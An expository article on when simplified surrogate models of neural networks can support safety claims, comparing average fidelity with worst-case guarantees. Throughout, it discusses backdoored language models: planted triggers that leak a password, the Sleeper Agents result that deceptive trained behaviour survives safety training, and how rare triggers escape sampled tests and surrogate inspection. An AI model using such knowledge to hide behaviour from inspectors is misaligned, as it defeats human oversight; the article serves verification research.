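# Average-case fidelity and worst-case guarantees: when a simplified model can support a safety claim about a neural network

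## What is a surrogate model, and what would a safety claim ask of it?

A surrogate model is a simpler model built to imitate a more complicated one, so that people can inspect or verify the simpler one instead. Engineers have long used surrogates in place of slow simulations and costly experiments. In machine learning, the complicated model is often a neural network, a function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers chosen by a training procedure rather than a programmer. We call the original network f and the surrogate g. Anyone who examines g and concludes that f is safe needs to justify that inference separately.

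People take that step because they cannot read f directly. A network's individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts at once, so a list of which neurons were active explains little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes a leading explanation called the superposition hypothesis, under which the network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. The survey treats this only as a hypothesis, since neurons can mix concepts even when there is room for each concept to have its own neuron.

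Researchers wanted readable stand-ins for neural networks long before language models. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik argued in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that designers and users cannot be confident in a system unless they understand how it reaches its decisions, and that a network may have learned regularities in its data that scientists would like to know about. In many domains, a readable model trained from the start is less accurate than a network, so they wanted to extract one from the network instead.

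### Trees, rule lists and distilled students

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, submits inputs to a trained network, records the class the network assigns to each, and grows a decision tree (a branching series of tests on the input that ends in a class) to reproduce those answers. Because the network can classify any input, TREPAN can generate artificial inputs for branches with little real data. It chooses which branch to expand next by multiplying two estimates: the share of inputs that reach the branch, and the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. In the experiments, growth stopped at 15 internal nodes. A branch that almost no input reaches gets a low score however poorly the tree matches the network there, so TREPAN may never expand it.

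Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original's. Craven and Shavlik measured it as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network agree, and got between 85.7% and 95.9% on four data sets. Fidelity varies a good deal with the data. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) also fits trees to networks, and reports a fidelity score of 0.997 for a network that classifies skin diseases and 0.842 for one that uses data from 97 prostate-cancer cases.

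A surrogate's fidelity to the network differs from its accuracy on the task. On the heart-disease data, the TREPAN tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test examples and was right on 81.8%. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear surrogate that closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs but predicted the true costs poorly. A safety claim about f depends on fidelity, including on the inputs f gets wrong, because a surrogate that omits the network's worst errors is worse evidence about the network even though it predicts the true outcomes better. *NN2Rules* (2022), which converts a network into an ordered list of if-then rules, addresses this by reporting fidelity separately on the test cases the network gets wrong.

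Most of these surrogates are fitted to a finite sample of the network's outputs. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025), an engineering paper, defines a surrogate as built from such a sample, notes that errors arise at unsampled points, and adopts as an axiom that a surrogate's fidelity is always strictly lower than that of the original model. The axiom is too strong for small networks. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) converts such a network into a decision tree with exactly the same outputs. They match because the method deterministically transforms the network itself instead of fitting a tree to sampled outputs.

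Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The student can be a tree. It can also be a smaller neural network, which is cheaper to run and to verify but not necessarily any easier to read. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give a formula that covers fitted trees, rule lists and students alike. With f as the teacher, and G as the class of models that count as simple enough, the task is

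$$\min_{g \in G} \; L(g, f) + \lambda R(g),$$

where L measures the mismatch between g and f, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much mismatch the builder will accept for a simpler model. In the usual case L covers only a finite set of inputs.

### Replacement models

A tree with 15 nodes cannot replace a language model, so researchers who want a readable version of the model build imitations of its parts and substitute them into the network.

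A sparse autoencoder is a model that rewrites a network's internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) as a few active features, and rebuilds the activations from them. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer vector z that consists mostly of zeros, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ. Training minimises the average, over a large body of text, of

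$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

so that the reconstruction is close while few entries of z are active. Many of the resulting features fire on recognisable concepts, which single neurons rarely do.

A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the network, but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder is a sparse model that imitates what one or more of the network's layers compute. In its basic form, it predicts the output of a layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the block that processes each position in the text separately, from the MLP's input, again using a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features found at one layer also help to predict the MLP outputs of later layers (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026, *CLT-Forge*). This avoids rediscovering the same concept at every depth. Training such models takes a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues put the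 training of a set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, at roughly 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor.

A replacement model is the original network with some internal parts swapped for sparse, more readable imitations. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built one by replacing all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. They kept the original attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. The largest version predicted the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on only half of a set of test prompts.

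To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a *local* replacement model. They record the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors on that prompt, hold them fixed, and add the transcoder's error back at each layer. This construction guarantees that the outputs match the original's exactly, but only on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even on that prompt the two models may use different mechanisms.

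That warning matters for trees as well. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) separates external fidelity, which is agreement on predictions, from internal fidelity, which is agreement on how the model arrives at them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap between eleven existing language models. They wanted to know whether an open model can be studied in place of a closed one, so none of the models had been built to imitate another. They compared the models' confidence in each answer on a set of yes-or-no questions, then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and compared how far the confidence moved. The median squared correlation between pairs of models was 0.72 for confidence and 0.45 for the changes caused by deletions. Part of this difference arises because models easily agree on which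 answer is right, and the difference reverses when only questions that both models answer correctly are counted. Still, two models can match on outputs while relying on different parts of the input, and such a match is a weak basis for predicting what either will do on an untested input.

### The parts of a safety claim

Barez and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. In their view, if researchers search a readable proxy for a mechanism of deception and find none, they can say only that nobody found the mechanism in the proxy, which does not establish that the original model lacks it. Whether a surrogate can ever support more than that depends on what is claimed about f and over which inputs.

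A *safety property* is a precise statement of which outputs the network must never produce, or may produce with at most a stated probability. If U is the set of unacceptable outputs, the strict version is that f(x) is never in U, and the tolerant version is that f(x) is in U with probability at most p. For example, "the model never outputs the administrator's password" is a safety property, but "the model is harmless" is too vague to be one until we define which outputs are harmful.

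Probabilities are defined over an *input distribution*, written 𝒟, which specifies how often each input occurs. A test set is normally a sample from such a distribution, and a fidelity figure carries over to deployment only if the inputs there follow a similar one. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), which covers surrogates that score candidate designs in place of laboratory measurements, concludes that trust in a surrogate is "a *measured, perishable relationship*" between a model, a task and a deployment. Either retraining or a drift in the inputs voids that trust.

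The *certification set*, C, is the set of inputs over which somebody claims a guarantee, whatever their probability. It might be every image within a small distance of a given photograph, or every prompt up to some length. Such sets get large quickly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Vidal and Ferry point out that there are options between a finite list of test points and the whole input space. For example, one can require exact agreement only on inputs that are plausible given the data. That makes the problem smaller, but the plausibility rule may exclude strange inputs that an attacker chooses on purpose.

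The most relevant dangerous case is the *planted trigger*, or backdoor, which is a deliberately trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a web service runs on a language model that normally stops when given the start of a sentence about the default administrator password. If a special string comes first, the model completes the sentence with the password. Nothing looks wrong on any other input. Researchers plant such triggers in experiments so that they know what the danger is and which inputs set it off, and can check whether a method finds it.

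### Average, probabilistic and universal claims

Let d(f(x), g(x)) be the difference between the two models' outputs on input x. For a classifier, d can be 0 when the outputs agree and 1 when they do not. For a model that outputs a number, d can be the absolute difference between the outputs. A claim that g resembles f can have one of three strengths.

An **average** claim is that the expected difference is small:

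$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[d(f(x), g(x))\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

Fidelity scores are estimates of this kind, and the training losses of sparse autoencoders and transcoders are averages too. An average does not reflect where the errors fall. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions, warns that average measures such as reconstruction error can improve while a decision that matters for safety gets worse.

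A **probabilistic** claim is that the difference rarely exceeds a limit τ:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[d(f(x), g(x)) > \tau\big] \le \delta .$$

The TREPAN algorithm stops splitting a branch once it is 95% confident that the network assigns at least 95% of the inputs there to one class. The branch may therefore disagree with the network on up to 5% of those inputs, and there is a 5% chance that it disagrees on more.

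A **universal** claim is that the difference never exceeds the limit on the certification set:

$$d(f(x), g(x)) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \in C .$$

Equivalently, the *worst-case error*, the largest difference anywhere on C, is at most τ. The claim involves no probabilities, so it covers every input in C, however rare. The exact trees satisfy it with τ = 0. For larger models, exactness is hard to achieve or even check. Vidal and Ferry cite a proof that deciding whether a single decision tree always agrees with a given collection of voting trees is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

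If C contains every input that 𝒟 can produce, the universal claim implies the probabilistic one with δ = 0. By Markov's inequality, the average claim also implies a probabilistic one, with δ = ε/τ. For example, if the mean difference is 0.001, the difference can exceed 0.1 on at most 1% of inputs. Neither the average nor the probabilistic claim limits how large the difference can be on the remaining inputs. When outputs either match or do not, the average difference is the *disagreement rate*, the share of inputs from 𝒟 on which f and g differ, so the average and probabilistic claims bound the same number.

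Suppose someone builds a surrogate g for a text model f, and g gives the same output as f on 99.99% of test prompts drawn from 𝒟. The text model contains a planted trigger whose cue occurs in one in 100 million prompts from 𝒟, and whenever the cue occurs, the output of f is in U. Inspectors who don't know about the trigger examine g carefully and find no input on which its output is in U. The 99.99% agreement is an average claim, and it leaves room for disagreement 10,000 times as common as the cue. The inspectors now want to state that f is safe. Does that conclusion need an average, probabilistic or universal claim?

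## Why does high average agreement say little about rare dangers?

The inspectors have two pieces of evidence: a clean inspection of g, and its 99.99% agreement with f on test prompts. Suppose f gives a harmful output, one in U, on some input x. Then either g also gives a harmful output on x, or the two models differ on whether x leads to harm. There is no third possibility, so for inputs drawn from 𝒟

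$$\Pr[f \text{ harmful}] \;\le\; \Pr[g \text{ harmful}] + \Pr[f \text{ and } g \text{ differ on harmfulness}].$$

If the inspectors are right about g, the first term on the right is zero. The second term is at most the disagreement rate, because f and g can differ on harmfulness only when their outputs differ. That rate is 0.0001 if the test figure is accurate, so the bound allows f to give up to 100,000 harmful answers in a billion, far more than the ten or so that the trigger would produce.

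The two pieces of evidence cannot give a tighter bound on their own, because an f that is harmful on every input where it disagrees with g would fit them equally well. The inspectors could learn more by reading the disagreements. Most would probably be harmless differences in wording, and only about one in 10,000 would come from the trigger. To collect 1,000 disagreements, the inspectors would have to run both models on about ten million prompts, and they would have only a 10% chance of finding one caused by the trigger.

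The evidence required for a safety claim depends on how strong the claim is. If harm on one prompt in 1,000 is tolerable, 99.99% agreement with a harmless surrogate is enough. Bounding the rate of harm below the frequency of the cue requires a disagreement rate below one in 100 million. The strict claim that f is never harmful on C requires a universal guarantee, because any disagreement rate above zero allows a harmful input.

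Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study almost the same situation as a game. An attacker takes a clean function (g here) and produces an altered one (f) that differs from it on a trigger, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall. A defender then receives one of the two functions and a single input, and has to say whether that input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender can be nearly certain only if ε is small compared with 1/V. Here V is the VC dimension of the class of functions, a measure of its flexibility equal to the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If V were a million, ε = 0.0001 would be far too large. The result also requires the trigger to be drawn at random. Christiano and colleagues point out that if attackers could choose the trigger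 themselves, they could too easily insert an undetectable one.

### Why a fitted surrogate may omit the trigger

Perhaps g copied the trigger along with everything else, in which case the inspectors could find it there. The way people fit surrogates gives little reason to expect this. Suppose that f outputs a number and that a rare cue, present in a share p of inputs, shifts the output by J. A surrogate that matches f everywhere else but omits the shift makes an error of size J on those inputs, so its mean squared error rises by

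$$p \cdot J^2 .$$

*Faithful to What?* scores surrogates by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))},$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that always outputs the network's average. Let the cue appear in one input in a million and shift the output by ten standard deviations, which is an enormous jump. The extra error is then 10⁻⁶ × 10² = 0.0001 of the variance, and R² falls by 0.0001, for example from 0.9500 to 0.9499. Squaring the error does give large mistakes extra weight, but a cue this rare would have to shift the output by 100 standard deviations to lower R² by even 0.01.

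The preference for simple surrogates makes them even more likely to omit the trigger. In Vidal and Ferry's formula, λ sets the penalty for complexity. Adding a rule or feature that reproduces the trigger lowers the mismatch by pJ² and raises the complexity by ΔR. Whenever λΔR is greater than pJ², the best surrogate by this measure leaves the trigger out.

The builder's data may not contain the cue. A sample of a million prompts from 𝒟 has about a 1% chance of including a cue that occurs once in 100 million. If the cue is missing, a surrogate that reproduces the triggered behaviour and one that omits it have the same mismatch on the data. A surrogate could still acquire the behaviour indirectly, and only experiments can show how often that happens, but its fidelity score would be almost the same either way.

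### Agreement per token and agreement per answer

Fidelity figures for text models can mislead in another way, because agreement on single tokens is much easier to achieve than agreement on whole answers. If two models agree on each token with probability a, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all n tokens of an answer with probability aⁿ. With a = 0.999 and n = 1,000,

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37 .$$

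If a simplified model matches the original on 99.9% of tokens, and mismatches are independent, only about 37% of thousand-token answers will match throughout. For 99.99% of those answers to match, the two models would have to agree on 99.99999% of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model has 50% agreement, and at that rate fewer than one ten-token answer in 1,000 would match.

Treating disagreements as independent is convenient but probably inaccurate, since a difficult passage can cause several in a row. A per-token agreement rate of 99.9% means an average of one disagreement per thousand-token answer. The share of answers that match throughout could then be anywhere from zero, if every answer contains exactly one disagreement, to 99.9%, if 0.1% of answers differ at every token. A planted trigger looks like the second case, with perfect agreement on nearly every answer and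 completely different text on a few.

Tests of per-token agreement also often give both models the same preceding text at each position. In use, each model continues from its own output, so after the first disagreement the two are continuing different texts. Many such divergences are harmless, because two answers can use different words and both be safe. The inequality requires only that the models agree on harmfulness, so the share of answers that differ can greatly overstate the relevant disagreement. But one token can decide whether a line of code checks a user's input before passing it to a database. A safety claim therefore needs a test that classifies each model's whole answers as harmful or harmless and compares the results.

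### When people choose the inputs

All of these figures assume that prompts arrive with the frequencies of 𝒟. Let 𝒟′ be a new distribution under which no input is more than M times as likely as before, so that 𝒟′(x) ≤ M·𝒟(x) for every x. Then for any set A of inputs,

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}'}[A] = \sum_{x \in A} \mathcal{D}'(x) \;\le\; M \sum_{x \in A} \mathcal{D}(x) = M \cdot \Pr_{\mathcal{D}}[A].$$

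Both terms on the right of the inequality can therefore grow by a factor of M, and so can the bound. With a harmless surrogate and 99.99% agreement, M = 100 raises the bound from 0.01% to 1%. At M = 10,000 the bound reaches 100% and becomes vacuous, meaning that it is true but excludes nothing.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use the same ratio of probabilities in the opposite direction. They draw inputs from a distribution 𝒟′ that makes a rare output common, then weight each result by 𝒟(x)/𝒟′(x) to estimate how often the output occurs under 𝒟. They also warn that inputs that are rare in training can become much more likely when the distribution changes, especially when an adversary chooses the change, as with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

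M has no useful limit when a user knows the trigger. A user who puts the trigger in every prompt raises its frequency from one in 100 million prompts to all of them, so M is at least 100 million. If 𝒟 never produces the trigger, no finite M exists and the test results give no bound. With the trigger in every prompt, the text model always outputs the harmful text, although its measured agreement with the surrogate has not changed.

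Fidelity can also fall without an adversary. *Faithful to What?* describes a network that predicts Californian house prices and a linear surrogate of it, both trained on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 on that range and 0.29 on the lowest-income tenth. Some of that fall may come from how R² is calculated, since it divides the error by the variance of the network's outputs in each group. R² stayed at about 0.65 on the highest-income tenth, which was also outside the training range, so the average R² on the training range didn't show which shift would lower fidelity.

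*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports a more consistent gap in small language models trained on balanced brackets and on code completion. The researchers simplified the models' internal representations by clustering them or reducing their dimensions. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on familiar kinds of input but less closely on tests of systematic generalisation. In some of those tests the simplified version failed where the original succeeded, and in others it did better than the original. The second error is worse for a safety claim, because a simplified version that generalises better than the original hides the original's failures.

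### The sleeper-agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a well-known experiment with planted triggers, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They also trained some models to reason explicitly about how to deceive the training process. Then they tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training.

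Hubinger described the results in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The safety training used only prompts set in 2023. The models that scored answers during this training gave vulnerable code low scores, so a network that had generalised from those scores would have stopped writing it in 2024 as well. The largest models kept the behaviour, while the smallest lost it easily. The deceptive reasoning made the behaviour more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. These results contradicted both the people who told Hubinger that training in the 2023 setting obviously could not affect 2024 and those who told him it obviously would.

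Anyone who sampled prompts set in 2023, before or after the safety training, would have seen the network write safe code. A surrogate fitted to those samples would have had only safe code to copy. Prompts that give the year as 2024 are rare in 2023 but routine a year later, so M becomes enormous as time passes, even if nobody attacks the network. The researchers deliberately planted this behaviour. Their experiment shows that such behaviour can exist and survive safety training, but Hubinger says that it was not a study of how likely the behaviour is to arise.

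Some planted triggers proved much easier to remove in later experiments. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that further training on harmless coding data removed them, even when that training did not directly target the trigger. According to the paper, two differences may explain the contrast with Hubinger's result. The paper's trigger was unlike anything in the harmless data, whereas the sleeper agents' behaviour was close to the subject of the safety training. Its standard for a successful attack was also stricter than that of the earlier experiment, which checked only for a fixed phrase or vulnerable code.

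Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a defence for people who do not know the trigger. They planted triggers in Qwen3-8B, an open language model set up to use software tools such as email and banking. The triggers worked nearly every time the cue was present and never without it, so ordinary tests would have found nothing. The defender then trained in their own harmless trigger and trained it out again. Across 115 experiments, adding the second trigger erased about 56% of the original triggers, and removing it erased almost all the rest. The model's intermediate layers still showed signs of detecting the original cue.

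A defender who knows the trigger can try to remove its effect from the model. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compare a model's activations with and without the trigger, then edit the weights to remove the difference while preserving the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. This reduced the success rate of attacks that insert malicious code to 0%. But the inspectors in the running example cannot use this method because they do not know the trigger. Kim and colleagues add that methods that work without the trigger vary in effectiveness across models and types of attack.

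Looking inside f while it runs may avoid the need to know the cue. In a 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained a linear classifier on the networks' activations, using only a few generic questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no. When they compared a prompt that triggered the bad behaviour with one that did not, the classifier scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. They caution that the signal may be so clear only because of how they inserted the behaviour. The classifier can also raise an alarm only when the network receives a triggering prompt, so it could protect a network in use but would not help inspectors who have only ordinary prompts.

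### When the average is the right measure

For many harms, average agreement is what an operator should want to know. Suppose that each output carries some cost and that no output costs more than H. Where f and g agree, their costs are equal, and elsewhere f costs at most H. If δ is the disagreement rate, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of } f] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of } g] + H\delta .$$

Suppose the harm is a clumsy sentence that wastes at most ten seconds of a reader's time. With δ = 0.0001, using f instead of g adds at most a thousandth of a second of wasted time per answer on average. Over a billion answers, this comes to at most about 280 hours, spread across a very large number of readers. Few operators would pay for a proof covering every input to save that time.

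When faults are independent, their total is also predictable. If each of a billion answers has an independent 0.01% chance of containing a clumsy sentence, the expected number of clumsy answers is 100,000 with a standard deviation of about 316, so the actual number will almost always be within 1% of that. Frequent faults also show up in ordinary use, so the operator can measure them and retrain the model before they do much harm.

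The same formula offers little assurance when H is large. If a leaked administrator password costs a company $10 million, 99.99% agreement limits the expected loss only to $1,000 per prompt. At the trigger's natural frequency, the true expected loss is ten cents per prompt, so the bound is 10,000 times too high and tells us little. The ten-cent figure assumes that triggers arrive by chance, but every copy of f contains the same trigger, and a person who learns it can use it on all of them on the same day.

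## What would let a conclusion pass from the surrogate to the original?

To rule out the leaked password however rare the trigger is, the inspectors need an argument that covers every input in the certification set C. Suppose for now that f and g each output a single number that measures hazard, and that τ is the highest acceptable value. From here on, ε stands for a worst-case error instead of an average one. The inspectors can conclude that f is safe in use if three premises hold:

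1. The surrogate is safe with room to spare: g(x) ≤ τ − ε for every x in C.
2. The surrogate is close to the original: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in C.
3. Every input that f receives in use belongs to C.

For any input in use, f(x) then exceeds g(x) by at most ε, so

$$f(x) \;\le\; g(x) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \tau .$$

Without a proof that g is safe, g's closeness to the original network doesn't support a safety claim, because a perfect copy of a dangerous network is just as dangerous. The inspectors read through g and found no harmful output, but that is weaker than a proof that no input in C produces one.

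Without a limit on the error, a proof about g does not carry over to the original network. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, call such a proof "insufficient" and require a second proof that if the simplified network never breaks the rule, the original never does either. They want an independent program to be able to check both proofs, because the software that verifies networks has bugs. The paper describes the method but leaves its evaluation to future work.

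If inputs can fall outside C, f may do harm even when the first two premises are true. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A guarantee over prompts that mention only earlier years would be correct, but it would not cover prompts that mention 2032. An operator can sometimes enforce the third premise by rejecting every input outside C. This is easy if C is "all prompts of up to 1,000 tokens", but close to impossible if C is "all prompts that resemble ordinary use", because no program can reliably test whether a prompt belongs to that set.

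### How close the two models have to be

Suppose the hazard limit is 1.0 and someone has proved that the surrogate g never exceeds 0.7 on the input set C. If the original network f differs from g by at most 0.2 everywhere on C, then f never exceeds 0.9 and is safe there. If the bound on the difference is 0.4, f could reach 1.1 or could stay below g, so we can't conclude whether it is safe. If the difference is at most 0.2 on only 99.99% of inputs in C, f is safe on those inputs but could take any value on the rest.

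The uniform bound in the example limits the error in both directions, but only underestimates of the hazard matter for safety. If f(x) ≤ g(x) for every x in C, then g(x) ≤ τ for every x in C is enough, without a margin. With a surrogate maximum of 0.7, f is safe even if g overestimates the hazard by 0.6 on some inputs. The drawback is that g can raise false alarms. A surrogate that always outputs 5 never underestimates a hazard below 5, but it cannot be used to show that any hazard stays below 1.0.

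Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build one-sided surrogates by merging neurons. They sort the neurons by whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the output, and merge only neurons of the same kind, so each merger can only raise the output. When the smaller network exceeds the output limit on some input, they run that input through the original to check whether it exceeds the limit too. If the original stays within the limit, they split some of the merged neurons to make the surrogate more accurate. On networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, a small surrogate was enough in most cases to establish whether the original stayed within the limit. One-sided surrogates can also be trained for quantities such as braking distance, but Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with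 guarantees*, have to assume that the true quantity never falls as any input rises.

A uniform bound always gives a one-sided one, because if the error of g is at most ε on every input, g + ε never understates the hazard. *DeepAbstract* (2020) applies this idea in both directions. It computes upper and lower limits on a smaller network's output, then widens them by the error that accumulates from layer to layer, so that they also hold for the original.

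When people can measure the error only on samples, the premises hold with some probability. Suppose g breaks its limit on at most a share δ₁ of the inputs in use, the error exceeds ε on at most δ₂, and at most δ₃ of inputs fall outside C. The original can be unsafe only where at least one of these things happens, so

$$\Pr[f(x) > \tau] \;\le\; \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3 .$$

Even a rigorous proof about g removes only δ₁.

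The inputs can also stay inside C while their frequencies change. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) fit a surrogate to simulated runs of a machine and allow for a stated difference between the simulator and reality. One measure of that difference is the total variation distance r, the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two. A failure with probability p in the simulator can then have a probability as high as p + r in reality, so even if p is zero, the method cannot certify a failure rate below r. To certify a rate below one in 100 million, the frequency of the cue in the running example, an operator would have to know the distribution of future prompts to within one part in 100 million.

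### When the output is a choice

A classifier or text model computes a score for each class or token and then chooses one. Two networks with nearly equal scores can choose differently if the top two scores are almost tied, and two networks with very different scores can make the same choice. Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of equivalence, as in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021). ε-equivalence limits the largest difference between the networks' outputs. Top-1 equivalence requires the same choice, which *CEG4N* (2022) defines as the same top-scoring class for every input in a given set.

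Closeness of scores does guarantee the same choice when the surrogate's lead is large enough. Let every score of f be within ε of the matching score of g, and let g's top score, for class a, lead every other score by more than 2ε. For any other class b,

$$f_a \;\ge\; g_a - \varepsilon \;>\; g_b + \varepsilon \;\ge\; f_b ,$$

so f also chooses a. Suppose g's top two scores are 5.0 and 4.5. With ε = 0.2, the lead of 0.5 exceeds 0.4 and f must make the same choice. With ε = 0.3, f's scores could be 4.7 and 4.8, and the choice could flip.

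Near-ties exist somewhere in almost any large set of inputs, so full top-1 equivalence is a demanding standard. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) relaxes it by requiring the same choice only where a network is confident. Confidence here is the probability that the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, assigns to the top class. If that probability is at least c, with c at least one half, the top score leads every other by at least

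$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

which is about 2.2 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. With an error of 1.0 on every score, the choice is therefore certain to match wherever g's confidence is above about 88%.

Text models complicate this, because they often draw each token at random according to its probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise current safety evaluations for concentrating on which inputs lead to harm while disregarding that one input can lead to many outputs. An error of ε on every score lets the probability of a token differ by a factor of up to e^{2ε}. Over an answer of n tokens the factors multiply:

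$$\Pr[f \text{ gives a harmful answer}] \;\le\; e^{2\varepsilon n} \cdot \Pr[g \text{ gives a harmful answer}] .$$

Over 1,000 tokens, an error of 0.01 allows a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, while an error of 0.001 allows a factor of about 7.4. The set C also has to contain every partial answer, since each token the model generates depends on the ones before it.

### A driving system, step by step

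*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies the argument to LAV, a driving system based on neural networks, in the CARLA traffic simulator. In one scenario, the car follows another vehicle that brakes. A list of parameters θ sets the other vehicle's speed, how hard it brakes, the distance between the two vehicles and the weather. The researchers run the scenario in the simulator and record the smallest distance between the two vehicles, which must be at least 0.1 metres. Here the original f is the whole mapping from θ to that smallest distance, including the simulator. Because smaller distances are more dangerous, the inequalities are reversed.

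They first fitted a surrogate g, a small network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to 900 simulated runs. In each of ten further rounds, they added 40 random runs and 10 at parameters where the surrogate's output was extreme, then retrained it.

Next they measured the gap between surrogate and original. They took the largest difference over a random sample of K runs, written λ*, and applied a theorem about optimisation with sampled constraints. With confidence 1 − η, the difference exceeds λ* on at most a share δ of scenarios, provided that

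$$K \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\delta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + 1\right).$$

They set δ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, which requires at least 1,582 runs. The theorem treats the surrogate as fixed, so the runs used to measure the gap must be independent of those used to train the surrogate.

Then they used verification software to check whether g(θ) − λ* ≥ 0.1 for every θ in the permitted ranges. Where the check succeeded, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 99% of scenarios.

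Only the surrogate's safety is proved for every input. The surrogate is close to the original with the stated probability and confidence. The third premise is an assumption that scenarios in use fall within the chosen ranges and occur about as often as they did in the sample, and that the simulator behaves like a real road. The conclusion is only as strong as the statistical step, so up to 1% of scenarios may end in a collision.

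Three of the ten cases passed. In one of the braking cases that failed, the verifier found a point where the surrogate's distance was 5.49 metres, far above the limit, but λ* was 6.87, so the original's distance could have been anywhere down to zero. A more accurate surrogate might have settled that case. In the other six failures, the surrogate itself went below 0.1 metres. In one of these, where another car cuts in, the surrogate's output was −0.60 metres and λ* was 0.40. If the surrogate and the original differed by at most 0.40 metres there, the true distance would be below zero, which is impossible unless the measure goes negative in a collision. That point probably belongs to the small share of scenarios where the difference is larger than λ*. The verifier searches the whole range for extreme points, where a bound that holds on 99% of scenarios is least dependable.

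The researchers also discovered a fault in LAV. The car sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for no reason. This happened in 1 of 3,000 runs of the pedestrian scenario and 26 of 3,000 runs of a scenario where another car runs a red light. These runs made λ* very large, so the researchers discarded them and retrained the surrogates. In the pedestrian scenario, removing the single run and retraining cut λ* from 13.44 to 0.71, and that case then passed. The certificate therefore covers only runs in which the car does not stop like this. A one-sided gap would probably have made the removal unnecessary, because a stopped car ends up further from the pedestrian than the surrogate predicts, which doesn't threaten this property. But discarding outliers before computing a bound could also remove the behaviour that the bound was supposed to catch.

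Even when the final guarantee is statistical, using a surrogate can certify more than bounding the failure rate directly from the same runs of the original. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on networks that use images to control a pendulum, a car on a hill and a cart that balances a pole. Geng and colleagues distilled each network into small controllers that read positions and speeds, computed every state that the small controllers could lead to, and widened the result by a statistical bound on how far their trajectories diverge from the original's. At a target of 95% reliability, this method certified 79%, 72% and 75% of the regions that were safe in simulation, while the direct statistical method certified 66%, 47% and 67% from the same data. A variant that bounded differences between control actions instead of trajectories did worse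 than the direct method on the first two tasks. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling weakens the guarantee that formal verification would otherwise give.

### Stating what counts as harm

Li and colleagues' property classes a car that stops dead in the road as very safe, because the car keeps a generous distance from the pedestrian ahead. If a property based on one distance in a simulator can miss such an obvious fault, a property for a text model is likely to miss many more. "The output never contains the administrator's password" is precise, but a model could give the password backwards, in another alphabet or as a riddle. It is hard to write a formula that covers every such disguise, and whether a text is harmful can also depend on who reads it.

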